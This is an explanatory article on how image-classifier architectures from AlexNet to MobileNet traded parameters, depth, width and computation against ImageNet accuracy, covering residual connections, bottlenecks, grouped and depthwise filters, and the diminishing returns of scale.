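# Is a bigger image classifier always better? Network architectures since 2012 and the diminishing returns of scale

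## Image classification, ImageNet and the measures of model size

Image classification means assigning an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "red fox" or "water bottle". Since 2012 the best programs for this have been neural networks. A neural network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, and ends with a score for every class. The arithmetic depends on a large set of adjustable numbers known as parameters, most of which are called weights. Training means running labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the scores match the labels better.

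AlexNet, which won over researchers in 2012, had about 60 million parameters. The largest image classifiers now have billions, and they are more accurate. It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from size, partly because "bigger" can mean at least five things and partly because the same improvement can look large or small depending on how it is measured.

### ImageNet and its competition

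Researchers compare image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014) reports that the full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. In papers, "ImageNet" without qualification nearly always means a 1,000-class subset that has not changed since 2012. This subset has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images for checking results, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private.

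The ImageNet team collected pictures by sending each class name to image search engines, along with synonyms and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture showed the object. Several people voted on each image, and the number of votes varied by class, since people agree on "cat" sooner than on "Burmese cat". When the team rechecked 1,500 test images, it found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. But it had asked workers only whether the named object was in the picture, not which of the other 999 classes were in it too. This is one reason later studies found a limit to the accuracy that ImageNet can measure.

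From 2010 to 2017 the organisers ran a yearly competition on this data. Every team trained on the same images and submitted guesses for the test images. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the picture shows which one the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images for which all five guesses are wrong. Top-1 accuracy, which most papers now quote, is the share for which the highest-ranked guess is correct. In the early years the organisers computed both measures, found that they ranked the teams in the same order, and from 2012 kept only top-5.

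The ImageNet challenge winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. The usual human benchmark of about 5% is less reliable than it seems, because it comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then missed 5.1% of 1,500 test images. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images, missed 12.0% of 258 test images. In July 2017, ImageNet (2017) announced that it was handing its challenges over to Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests.

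### What a convolutional layer costs

Most networks in that competition after 2012 were convolutional. The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of grids, called channels. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. Deeper in the network there may be hundreds, each marking where in the image some pattern occurs. A 3x3 filter covers a 3x3 square of positions across all the input channels, multiplies each value there by a weight, and adds the products to give one output number. Sliding the filter over the whole grid produces one output channel, so a layer with 256 output channels has 256 filters.

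Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, write the cost as a product. For filters K positions wide, M input channels, N output channels and a grid of F by F positions:

weights = K × K × M × N

multiply-adds = K × K × M × N × F × F

A layer of 3x3 filters with 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, not counting the bias, a constant that each filter usually adds. On a 14x14 grid, the layer uses each weight 196 times, so it needs about 116 million multiply-adds per image. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition.

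Doubling the width to 512 channels gives the layer 2.36 million weights and 462 million multiply-adds, four times as many of each. The factor is four because the output channels of one layer are the input channels of the next, so M and N both double. The first layer is an exception, since a photograph still has three channels. Doubling the depth instead, by stacking a second 256-channel layer on the first, gives 1.18 million weights and 231 million multiply-adds, twice the original numbers.

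A higher resolution adds computation to a convolutional layer but no weights. On a 28x28 grid the 256-channel layer still has 589,824 weights, but it needs 462 million multiply-adds. Howard and colleagues trained MobileNet, a network for phones, on images 224 pixels wide and again on images 128 pixels wide. Both versions have 4.2 million parameters. The first needs 569 million multiply-adds and reaches 70.6% top-1 accuracy, while the second needs 186 million and reaches 64.4%.

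### Five meanings of "bigger"

A network can be bigger in its number of parameters, the operations it needs per image, its running time on real hardware, the compute used to train it, or the amount of data it learned from. These measures often rise together within one family of networks but diverge across families, sometimes widely.

The number of parameters determines how much storage a network needs. *Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful* (Iandola and Keutzer, 2017) describes SqueezeNet, which matches AlexNet's accuracy with 1.2 million parameters instead of 60 million. It therefore takes up 4.8 megabytes, one fiftieth of AlexNet's 240. Yet the original SqueezeNet does slightly more arithmetic than AlexNet, with 0.82 billion operations per image against 0.71 billion, according to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, a public list of pre-trained classifiers. Most of AlexNet's weights are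 in fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image, whereas a convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position of its output grid.

The mismatch between parameter count and computation can be even larger in vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the vision transformer ViT-B that differ only in patch size. With patches 8 pixels wide, ViT-B has 86.5 million parameters, needs 78.5 billion operations and takes 7.17 milliseconds per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has more parameters, 95.3 million, but needs only 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds, which is about 65 times faster.

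Operation counts are also an imperfect measure. Multiplying two lists of n numbers pairwise and summing the products takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) points out that some papers count this as about 2n operations and others as n, so two papers can differ by a factor of two over the same network. The count also leaves out the time a chip spends fetching numbers from memory and how much of the work it can do in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues scaled up a small vision transformer in two ways, either deepening it to 48 layers or making its layers much wider, with about the same number of parameters and operations. The deep version was the clear choice on those two measures but not on measured time, because a chip can spread the arithmetic of a wide layer over many units at once, while each layer of a deep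 network has to wait for the one before. Measured speed is closer to what a user notices, but it changes with the chip and the software, so speeds from different papers are hard to compare.

Training compute is roughly the number of operations per image, times the number of training images, times the number of passes through them, times three. The factor of three arises because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as classifying the image. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 25.6 million parameters, needs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds per image, so ninety passes through ImageNet take about 1.4 × 10^18. The size of the finished network does not reflect how it was trained. PyTorch offers two sets of parameters for ResNet-50, from an older and a newer training recipe, which score 76.1% and 80.9% respectively.

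Training cost is also easy to misread. Dehghani and colleagues show that a large ResNet learns faster on a short training schedule than on a long one but ends at a clearly lower accuracy, so a comparison that stops early picks the wrong schedule. The importance of training cost also depends on how a classifier is used. The same paper cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing goes into running finished models. Training is therefore a minor expense for a classifier in heavy use, but the main expense for one that its owners must keep retraining.

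### Diminishing returns

Returns to size diminish when each further doubling removes less error than the one before. The simplest formula with this property is a power law:

error = a × compute^(−b)

Here a is the error at one unit of compute, and b determines how steeply the error falls as compute grows. If a is 20% and b is 0.3, ten units of compute bring the error down to about 10%, a hundred units to 5%, and a thousand to 2.5%. The first tenfold increase lowers the error by ten percentage points and takes nine extra units, while the third lowers it by only 2.5 points and takes 900.

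Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured a curve of this kind on ImageNet, but against the number of training images rather than compute. They trained ResNets with 10 to 200 layers on slices of the dataset, from one image per class to 800, and looked for the best-fitting network at each slice. Below about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, error followed a power law, with b equal to 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5. Halving the top-1 error would therefore take about nine times as many images, and halving the top-5 error about four times as many, even though both measures score the same networks on the same data.

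The best network also grew with the data, by about half for every doubling of the images. If operations grow in proportion to parameters, as they do when a network is only widened, each doubling of the data takes about three times the compute, and halving the top-1 error takes roughly 34 times. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why an exponent for data cannot be used as an exponent for compute. For images, Hestness and colleagues tried only ResNets, but in language modelling and speech recognition they compared quite different architectures and found that the choice changed a at most and left b almost the same. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes regions where error also falls as a power law in model size while the data stay fixed. Forecasters have since fitted such curves to published ImageNet results.

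As long as error follows a power law in compute, each doubling of compute removes the same proportion of the remaining error, about 19% when b is 0.3. The gain in percentage points therefore shrinks as accuracy rises. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the errors, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.1%. On a million photographs, the first improvement means 10,000 fewer mistakes and the second 1,000 fewer.

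The competition's results look different on the two scales. The errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2015 and 2017 come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
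| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) |

The error rate fell by more percentage points in 2012 than in any later year, so progress seems to slow on that measure, but the 2014 and 2015 winners removed a larger share of the remaining errors. The steps before 2012 are a little less comparable because the organisers changed some of the classes in 2011 and again in 2012. The winners also differed in many ways besides size, and some teams, including the 2013 winner, averaged the answers of several networks.

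### Pre-training and the ways to test a network

The discussion so far assumes a network that learns from ImageNet alone, but many of the largest classifiers train on other data first. Pre-training means training first on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning means continuing to train the same network on the task of interest. A linear probe freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a linear classifier, a single layer of weights, on its outputs. It is a stricter test than fine-tuning because the score reflects what the network had already learned to pick out. Zero-shot classification involves no training on the task. A model that has learned to match images with text compares the picture with a written description of each class and picks the closest.

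The way a model is tested can change its score more than a large increase in size would. PyTorch lists the vision transformer ViT-H/14, pre-trained on photographs with hashtags, at 85.7% top-1 accuracy with a linear classifier on the frozen network and at 88.6% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap, because the fine-tuned version also takes in larger images. Both versions have about 633 million parameters, but the fine-tuned one needs 1,017 billion operations per image, compared with 167 billion for the other.

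## 2012 to 2017: deeper networks, residual connections and the first limits of depth

Differences in testing methods also make it harder to compare the networks that researchers built for the ImageNet competition between 2012 and 2017. Papers from those years use at least three methods. In single-crop testing, researchers shrink the picture, cut one square from its centre, usually 224 pixels wide, and run the network once. Ten-crop testing uses the centre and the four corners, adds their mirror images and averages the ten results. Multi-scale testing repeats the process with the picture at several sizes. ResNet-152 has a top-1 error of 23.0% on a single crop. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the network, reports 21.4% on ten crops and 19.4% at multiple scales. This 3.6-point range is about twice the difference between ResNet-152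 and a network a third as deep when both are tested by any one method. Competition entries usually also averaged the results of several networks, which lowers the error further.

### AlexNet and VGG

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition, has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million parameters. Between layers it applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. To keep the network from memorising the training images, the researchers trained it on randomly cropped, mirrored and colour-shifted copies. They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

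Their entry won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 16.4% given earlier for 2012 is the same team's result without outside data, from averaging five networks. The 15.3% result includes networks that the team had pre-trained on the wider ImageNet collection. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) gives a single AlexNet's top-5 error as 18.2% on the validation images. The 2011 winner had used shallow image features rather than a deep network, so most of the 2012 drop in error came from a change of method, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of extra size.

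Simonyan and Zisserman's own networks are better evidence because they differ in depth and little else. These VGG networks, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, have 11 to 19 layers and use 3x3 filters almost throughout. Small filters limit the number of weights that the extra depth requires. Three 3x3 layers in a row respond to a 7x7 region of their input, since each layer after the first extends that region by one position on every side. With C channels throughout, the three layers need 3 × (3 × 3 × C × C) = 27C² weights, while a single 7x7 layer needs 49C². The three layers also apply ReLU three times instead of once. To test the benefit of small filters, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced every pair of 3x3 layers in their 13-layer network with one 5x5 layer, and the top-1 error rose by about seven percentage points.

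With training and test pictures at one fixed size, Simonyan and Zisserman's 11-layer network had a top-1 error of 29.6%. Thirteen layers lowered it to 28.7% and sixteen to 27.0%, but nineteen gave 27.3%. When they varied the size of the training pictures, the 19-layer network beat the 16-layer one by 0.1 points, and with multi-scale testing the two tied at 24.8%. Varying the training size lowered the 16-layer network's error by 1.2 points at the same test size, more than going from 16 to 19 layers did under any setting. Filter size also mattered. Another 16-layer version used 1x1 filters, which cover one grid position at a time, in the three layers beyond the thirteenth, and its error was 28.1%, compared with 27.0% for the first version.

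Simonyan and Zisserman thought that deeper networks might still help on larger datasets, which would mean the flattening was specific to ImageNet. That now seems doubtful, because a network eight times as deep soon did better on the same images. Training was at least part of the problem. A bad choice of starting weights could stall a deep network, so they trained the 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. After submitting the paper, they found that better random starting weights would have made this unnecessary.

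VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and most of them have little to do with its depth. The last convolutional stage produces 512 channels on a 7x7 grid, and the first fully connected layer joins each of those 25,088 numbers to each of 4,096 units:

7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096 = 102,760,448 weights

The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 holds about three quarters of the network's parameters but does less than 1% of its 15.5 billion multiply-adds. The thirteen convolutional layers hold about 15 million weights and do nearly all the arithmetic. Increasing VGG's depth from 11 to 19 layers therefore raised the total parameter count only from 133 million to 144 million, although the convolutional weights more than doubled, from about 9 million to 20 million.

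### How GoogLeNet managed with 7 million parameters

VGG came second to GoogLeNet in the 2014 classification contest, with a top-5 error of 7.3% against 6.7%. Both teams averaged seven networks. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet as 22 layers deep, with a budget of 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, a tenth of what VGG-16 needs. The parameters in the paper's list of layers add up to about 6.8 million, a twentieth of VGG-16's. The paper says GoogLeNet has twelve times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but the ratio is nearer nine if AlexNet has 60 million.

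GoogLeNet consists mostly of Inception modules. Each module processes its input along four parallel paths, with 1x1 filters, 3x3 filters, 5x5 filters and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. It then stacks the four outputs. To reduce computation, the module applies 1x1 convolutions before the 3x3 and 5x5 filters. A 1x1 filter mixes the channels at a single position, so a layer with fewer 1x1 filters than input channels leaves fewer channels for the larger filters to process.

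The first Inception module receives 192 channels on a 28x28 grid, and its 5x5 path produces 32 channels. Applied directly, the 5x5 filters would cost

5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights, and 153,600 × 28 × 28 ≈ 120 million multiply-adds.

GoogLeNet first squeezes the 192 channels to 16:

1 × 1 × 192 × 16 = 3,072 weights

5 × 5 × 16 × 32 = 12,800 weights

The total is 15,872 weights and about 12 million multiply-adds, roughly a tenth of what the direct convolution needs. Over the whole module, the 1x1 layers cut the arithmetic from about 303 million multiply-adds to 128 million. They also limit the number of output channels. Pooling cannot reduce the number of channels, so without a 1x1 layer after it the module would output 416 channels instead of 256, and every later module would have more input channels to process.

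Most of the twentyfold gap in parameters between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet comes from their fully connected layers. VGG-16 has three, which hold about 124 million weights. GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 channels over the grid and feeds those averages to a single fully connected layer of about a million weights. The convolutional part of VGG-16 is only about two and a half times larger than GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet's 1x1 layers and early shrinking of the grid matter more for the amount of computation than for the number of parameters.

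GoogLeNet seems to have roughly matched larger networks in accuracy at a small fraction of their size, though the comparison depends on the test. With ten-crop testing, He and colleagues list top-5 error at 9.15% for GoogLeNet and 9.33% for VGG-16. With heavier testing, Simonyan and Zisserman's best single network reached 7.0%, against 7.9% for a single GoogLeNet. Szegedy and colleagues also trained a deeper and wider Inception network, which did slightly worse. They cautioned that the design's success did not prove the principles that had led them to it.

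### The degradation problem and residual connections

The GoogLeNet team attached extra classifiers to the middle of their 22-layer network, hoping to strengthen the gradient in the early layers. The gradient determines how training adjusts each weight, and training computes it backwards from the output, one layer at a time. By 2015, better starting weights and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, had made training easier, so networks with tens of layers could at least be trained.

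He and colleagues found that deeper networks did not train well. They built two VGG-style networks without residual connections, one with 18 layers and one with 34, and tested both on ten crops of each image. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.9%, and the 34-layer network had 28.5%. They called this increase in error with depth the degradation problem.

The 34-layer network had a higher error than the 18-layer one on the training images themselves, from start to finish, so the problem was not overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. The deeper network also had enough capacity to match the shallower one, since one could copy the 18 trained layers into it and set the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. Good weights for the 34-layer network therefore existed, but training failed to find them. Kaiming He and colleagues trained three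 times as long and the problem remained. They also measured the gradients and found them healthy, so they doubted that the cause was gradients shrinking to nothing on their way back through the layers.

Their remedy follows from the copying argument. Suppose that a few stacked layers ought to compute some function H(x) of their input x. Define the residual as the change that the layers should make to x:

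F(x) = H(x) − x

Then let the layers compute F instead of H, and add x back through a shortcut connection that skips them:

y = F(x) + x, where F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x) for a block of two layers with weights W₁ and W₂

If a residual block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push the block's weights towards zero. Plain layers would have to learn to reproduce their input exactly, through a ReLU. The shortcut has no parameters and needs one addition per value. It needs a 1x1 convolution only where the number of channels changes, to make the shapes match.

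Chaining the blocks shows what kind of network this makes. Leaving out the ReLU that the original design applies after each addition, the output of L blocks is

x_L = x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_L

so each block adds a correction to a running total. The derivative of a block's output with respect to its input is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the gradient a direct way back to the early layers even where F′ is tiny.

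With shortcuts, the 18-layer network's error hardly changed, at 27.9%, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. The plain and residual versions had the same number of parameters. He and colleagues also found that layers in a residual network produce smaller outputs than plain layers, and smaller still as the network gets deeper, which fits the idea that each layer makes a small correction. The shortcuts matter even more at 50 layers. When Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016) removed them from ResNet-50 in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, its single-crop error rose from 23.9% to 31.2%.

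The failure of plain networks is better established than its cause. He and colleagues guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly and left the question open. In *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, Hardt and Ma (2016) proved that linear residual networks of any depth have no bad local optima, meaning no settings where training could get stuck short of the best answer. Linear networks have no ReLU, so the proof supports the intuition that residual connections make training easier but does not explain real classifiers.

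To limit computation in networks deeper than 34 layers, He and colleagues adopted the 1x1 reduction. Their bottleneck block reduces 256 channels to 64 with 1x1 filters, applies 3x3 filters to the 64, and restores 256 with 1x1 filters. This takes 256 × 64 + 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 64 × 256 ≈ 70,000 weights, compared with about 1.18 million for two 3x3 layers on the full 256 channels.

With ten-crop testing, the 50-layer network had a top-1 error of 22.85%, the 101-layer network 21.75% and the 152-layer network 21.43%. Going from 50 to 101 layers added 3.8 billion multiply-adds and lowered the error by 1.1 points. Going from 101 to 152 added 3.7 billion and lowered it by only 0.3. Even the 152-layer network needed only 11.3 billion multiply-adds, fewer than VGG-16. An ensemble of six ResNets won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

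### Why 1,202 layers did worse than 110

Shortcuts made it possible to test how much depth alone could improve accuracy. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes, with 50,000 used for training. The test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, then rose to 7.93% at 1,202. The 1,202-layer network had 19.4 million parameters but did worse than a 32-layer network with fewer than half a million, which had an error of 7.51%.

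The 1,202-layer network trained successfully, getting under 0.1% of its training pictures wrong, about as few as the 110-layer one. But it made more mistakes on new pictures. Kaiming He and colleagues put this down to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters are a lot for 50,000 small pictures, and suggested that stronger regularisation (any measure that discourages a network from memorising) might help. The 110-layer network's 6.43% error is the best of five runs that average 6.61%, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks, but still more than a percentage point.

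The same team offered one answer in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), which moves batch normalisation and ReLU in front of the convolutions so that no ReLU alters the running total between blocks. A 1,001-layer network built this way, with 10.2 million parameters, had an error rate of 4.92%. The new order made the network easier to train. In networks of 110 and 164 layers, it also lowered the test error while slightly raising the final training loss, as a regulariser does.

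Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, kept the 1,202-layer network as it was and changed its training. For each batch of images they drop whole residual blocks at random, and the shortcut carries the signal past the gap. Block number l out of L survives with probability

p_l = 1 − (l / L) × 0.5

so early blocks nearly always stay and the last one takes part half the time. A 110-layer network has 54 such blocks, and about 40 of them are active in an average step, which cuts training time by a quarter. At test time every block works, with its output multiplied by p_l to make up for its absences.

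Without this method, the 1,202-layer network had an error rate of 6.67% in these experiments, better than in the original paper but still behind the 110-layer network's 6.41%. With it, the error rates fell to 4.91% for the 1,202-layer network and 5.25% for the 110-layer one. Since the deeper network now did better, the original result looks more like a limit of the training recipe on a small dataset than a limit of depth. But the gain was small for eleven times as many layers, at 34 fewer errors per 10,000 images.

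Stochastic depth did not improve accuracy on ImageNet. A 152-layer network had a top-1 error of 21.98% with the method and 21.78% without it, after the same number of passes through the data. Huang and colleagues suspected that 152 layers were still too few for the method to be needed on ImageNet. They credited the gains on CIFAR-10 partly to stronger gradients, which they did measure in the first layer, and partly to an averaging effect, as if training had combined many networks of different depths.

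### Width and feature reuse

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, thought that thousand-layer networks wasted most of their layers. The shortcuts that make these networks trainable also let the signal bypass any block, so nothing forces a given block to learn much. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used fewer layers with more channels in each. Their 40-layer network, four times as wide as the original design, had an error rate of 4.53% on CIFAR-10 with 8.9 million parameters, against 4.92% for the 1,001-layer network with 10.2 million. It also trained eight times faster, since graphics chips handle wide layers more efficiently than many thin ones. A 16-layer network with 11 million parameters lowered the error rate to 4.27%.

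Widening the networks also eventually stopped helping. In a separate set of runs with the width fixed at eight times the original, going from 22 to 40 layers doubled the parameters and raised the error from 4.38% to 4.66%. Widening a 28-layer network from ten to twelve times the original width raised the error from 4.17% to 4.33%. These differences are small, but the extra 16 to 18 million parameters did not improve accuracy in either case.

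On ImageNet, widening a network without deepening it took many parameters. Tripling the width of ResNet-18 raised its parameter count from 11.7 to 101.8 million and lowered its single-crop error to 24.06%, about the same as the 24.01% that the standard ResNet-50 reaches with 25.6 million. Zagoruyko and Komodakis did better by widening the middle of ResNet-50's bottleneck blocks. The resulting network had an error of 21.9%, slightly lower than ResNet-152's, and was about a fifth faster than ResNet-152. Their view that ImageNet networks don't need more than 50 layers is based on computing time, not accuracy, as a 200-layer ResNet still had an error a quarter of a point lower than the wide network's.

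The other answer to wasted layers was to make later layers reuse the features computed by earlier ones. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, stacked side by side instead of added. A block of L layers therefore has L(L + 1)/2 connections, compared with L in a plain block. Each layer can be very narrow because it only adds a few channels to those already available. In the ImageNet versions each layer adds 32, so the sixth layer of a block that starts with 64 channels receives 64 + 5 × 32 = 224 channels and outputs 32.

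On CIFAR-10, a 100-layer DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters had an error rate of 4.51%. The 1,001-layer ResNet, with more than twelve times as many parameters, had an error rate of 4.62% in its best setting. Huang and colleagues measured the weights in a trained DenseNet and found that layers throughout a block used outputs from its first layers. But quadrupling a DenseNet's parameters slightly raised its CIFAR-10 error, from 5.77% to 5.83%, when the training data did not include mirrored or shifted copies of the pictures.

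The saving is larger in parameters than in operations. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) compares the standard design with one whose later blocks add more channels per layer. The variant uses parameters less efficiently but is much more competitive in operations, so which design is better depends on whether computation or storage matters more.

### Parallel paths and channel weights

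Xie and colleagues kept the residual block and split its middle into parallel paths. Where a ResNet bottleneck squeezes 256 channels to 64, their ResNeXt block has 32 paths that each squeeze 256 channels to 4, and it adds up the results. The cost is almost the same:

32 × (256 × 4 + 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 + 4 × 256) ≈ 70,000 weights

The same block can be built as a wider 3x3 layer in which each filter sees only one group of channels. AlexNet had used two such groups to spread the network over two graphics chips. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with blocks of this kind lowered the single-crop error from 23.9% to 22.2% at equal network size.

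"Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks" compared three ways of doubling the arithmetic of ResNet-101, which has an error of 22.0%. Doubling the depth to 200 layers gave 21.7%, widening gave 21.3%, and doubling the number of paths gave 20.7%. This is the cleanest comparison from the period of different uses of the same extra compute, and depth helped least. However, chips of the time handled grouped filters badly. A 101-layer ResNeXt took 0.95 seconds per training step, against 0.70 for a ResNet with about the same operation count.

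Xie and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too easy to show what their networks could do. They trained the same pairs of networks on 6.8 million images in 5,000 classes and tested them on the usual 1,000. ResNeXt-50's lead over ResNet-50 grew from 1.7 points to 2.7, and the lead at 101 layers grew from 0.8 to 2.0. The experiment supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because all four networks scored worse than when trained on the smaller set, having trained on each image only a fifth as often.

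The last winner of the competition, described in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu and colleagues, 2017), adds a small side branch to each block, which requires almost no extra arithmetic. The branch averages each channel over the grid and passes the resulting numbers through two fully connected layers to get a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel. The block then multiplies each channel by its weight. This lets the network adjust the strength of each channel based on the whole picture, whereas a 3x3 filter covers only a small part of the grid at a time.

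Adding the squeeze-and-excitation branch to ResNet-50 raised its operations from 3.86 to 3.87 billion and its parameters by a tenth. Top-5 error fell from 7.48% to 6.62%, close to the 6.52% of ResNet-101, which needs twice as many operations. Each training step took 10% longer, though, a larger increase than the operation count suggests. Making the branches bigger did not help. A version with 45.7 million parameters had the same top-1 error, 22.3%, as one with 28.1 million trained in the same way. An ensemble of these networks won the 2017 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 2.25%, and the team's largest single network, SENet-154, reached 18.7% top-1 error on one crop.

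### The networks compared

The table gives ImageNet validation errors for a single crop 224 pixels wide. Asterisks mark ten-crop errors, which are a percentage point or two lower than single-crop errors for the same network.

| Network | Year | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 | 0.7 | 40.7%* | 18.2%* |
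| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 | 15.5 | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 6.8 | 1.5 | – | 9.2%* |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 25.6 | 3.9 | 24.8% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 101 | 44.5 | 7.6 | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60.2 | 11.3 | 22.4% | 6.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 2016 | 50 | 68.9 | 11.4 | 21.9% | 6.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2016 | 50 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2016 | 101 | 44 | 8.0 | 21.2% | 5.6% |
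| DenseNet-201 | 2016 | 201 | 20 | 4.3 | 22.6% | 6.3% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 2017 | 50 | 28.1 | 3.9 | 23.3% | 6.6% |

Hu and colleagues retrained the VGG, ResNet and ResNeXt networks in one setup, and the table uses their errors for those networks and for SE-ResNet-50. The errors for wide ResNet and DenseNet come from the papers that introduced them, and the operation counts for both are calculated from their layer sizes. The table lists 3.9 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50, but the figure elsewhere is 4.1 billion because some versions shrink the grid one layer later.

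Differences of a few tenths of a point between rows from different papers mean little. ResNet-101 has a single-crop error of 23.2% in Hu and colleagues' runs, 22.4% in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's and 22.0% in Xie and colleagues', a range nearly as wide as the gain from doubling ResNet-50's depth. The larger differences hold despite this variation. ResNeXt-50 does about as well as ResNet-152 with well under half the parameters and arithmetic, and VGG-16, the largest network in the table, is one of the least accurate. Training can matter more than any of these differences, since the newer PyTorch recipe for ResNet-50 brings its error down to 19.1%, lower than any in the table.

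### Which ideas current networks still use

Vision transformers and the transformers behind today's language models use residual connections in every layer, adding the layer's output to its input. Both usually normalise the signal before each layer's main computation, much as the 1,001-layer ResNet did. Stochastic depth, often called "drop path", is a standard part of training recipes for large vision transformers and modern convolutional networks. It has not fully solved the problem it was meant for, as very deep vision transformers later also ran into limits on depth.

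MobileNet and most efficient convolutional networks since then use an extreme form of grouped filters, with one filter per channel, and many also use the squeeze-and-excitation branch. The 1x1 convolution is still the usual way to change the number of channels, and averaging over the grid has replaced VGG's huge fully connected layers in nearly all convolutional classifiers. Hand-tuned Inception modules and DenseNet's all-to-all connections are much rarer in new designs, though DenseNets are still used in medical imaging. Plain stacks without shortcuts have almost disappeared from large networks.

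## 2017 to 2022: scaling rules, training recipes and small networks that match large ones

### One filter per channel

An ordinary convolutional layer does two jobs at once. It looks for patterns across neighbouring positions, and it mixes the channels. MobileNet, which Howard and colleagues designed for phones, gives each job its own layer. A depthwise layer slides a single filter over each input channel and leaves the channels separate. A layer of 1x1 filters then mixes the channels at every position. The pair is a depthwise separable convolution, and with the symbols of the earlier cost formula it needs

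K × K × M × F × F + M × N × F × F multiply-adds.

An ordinary layer takes K × K × M × N × F × F multiply-adds, and a depthwise separable layer takes 1/N + 1/K² times as many. With 3x3 filters, the reduction approaches ninefold as N grows but never reaches it.

The first section priced an ordinary layer with 512 channels in and out, on a 14x14 grid, at 462 million multiply-adds. Split in two, the same layer costs

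3 × 3 × 512 × 14 × 14 ≈ 0.9 million for the depthwise filters, and

512 × 512 × 14 × 14 ≈ 51.4 million for the 1x1 filters.

The total is 52.3 million multiply-adds, 8.8 times fewer than for a standard convolution, and the number of weights falls from 2.36 million to 0.27 million. Almost everything that remains is channel mixing by 1x1 filters, which account for 95% of the arithmetic across all of MobileNet.

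Howard and colleagues also built MobileNet with ordinary convolutions, and that version reached 71.7% top-1 accuracy with 4.9 billion multiply-adds and 29.3 million parameters. The separable version was only 1.1 points less accurate, with about a ninth of the multiply-adds and a seventh of the parameters.

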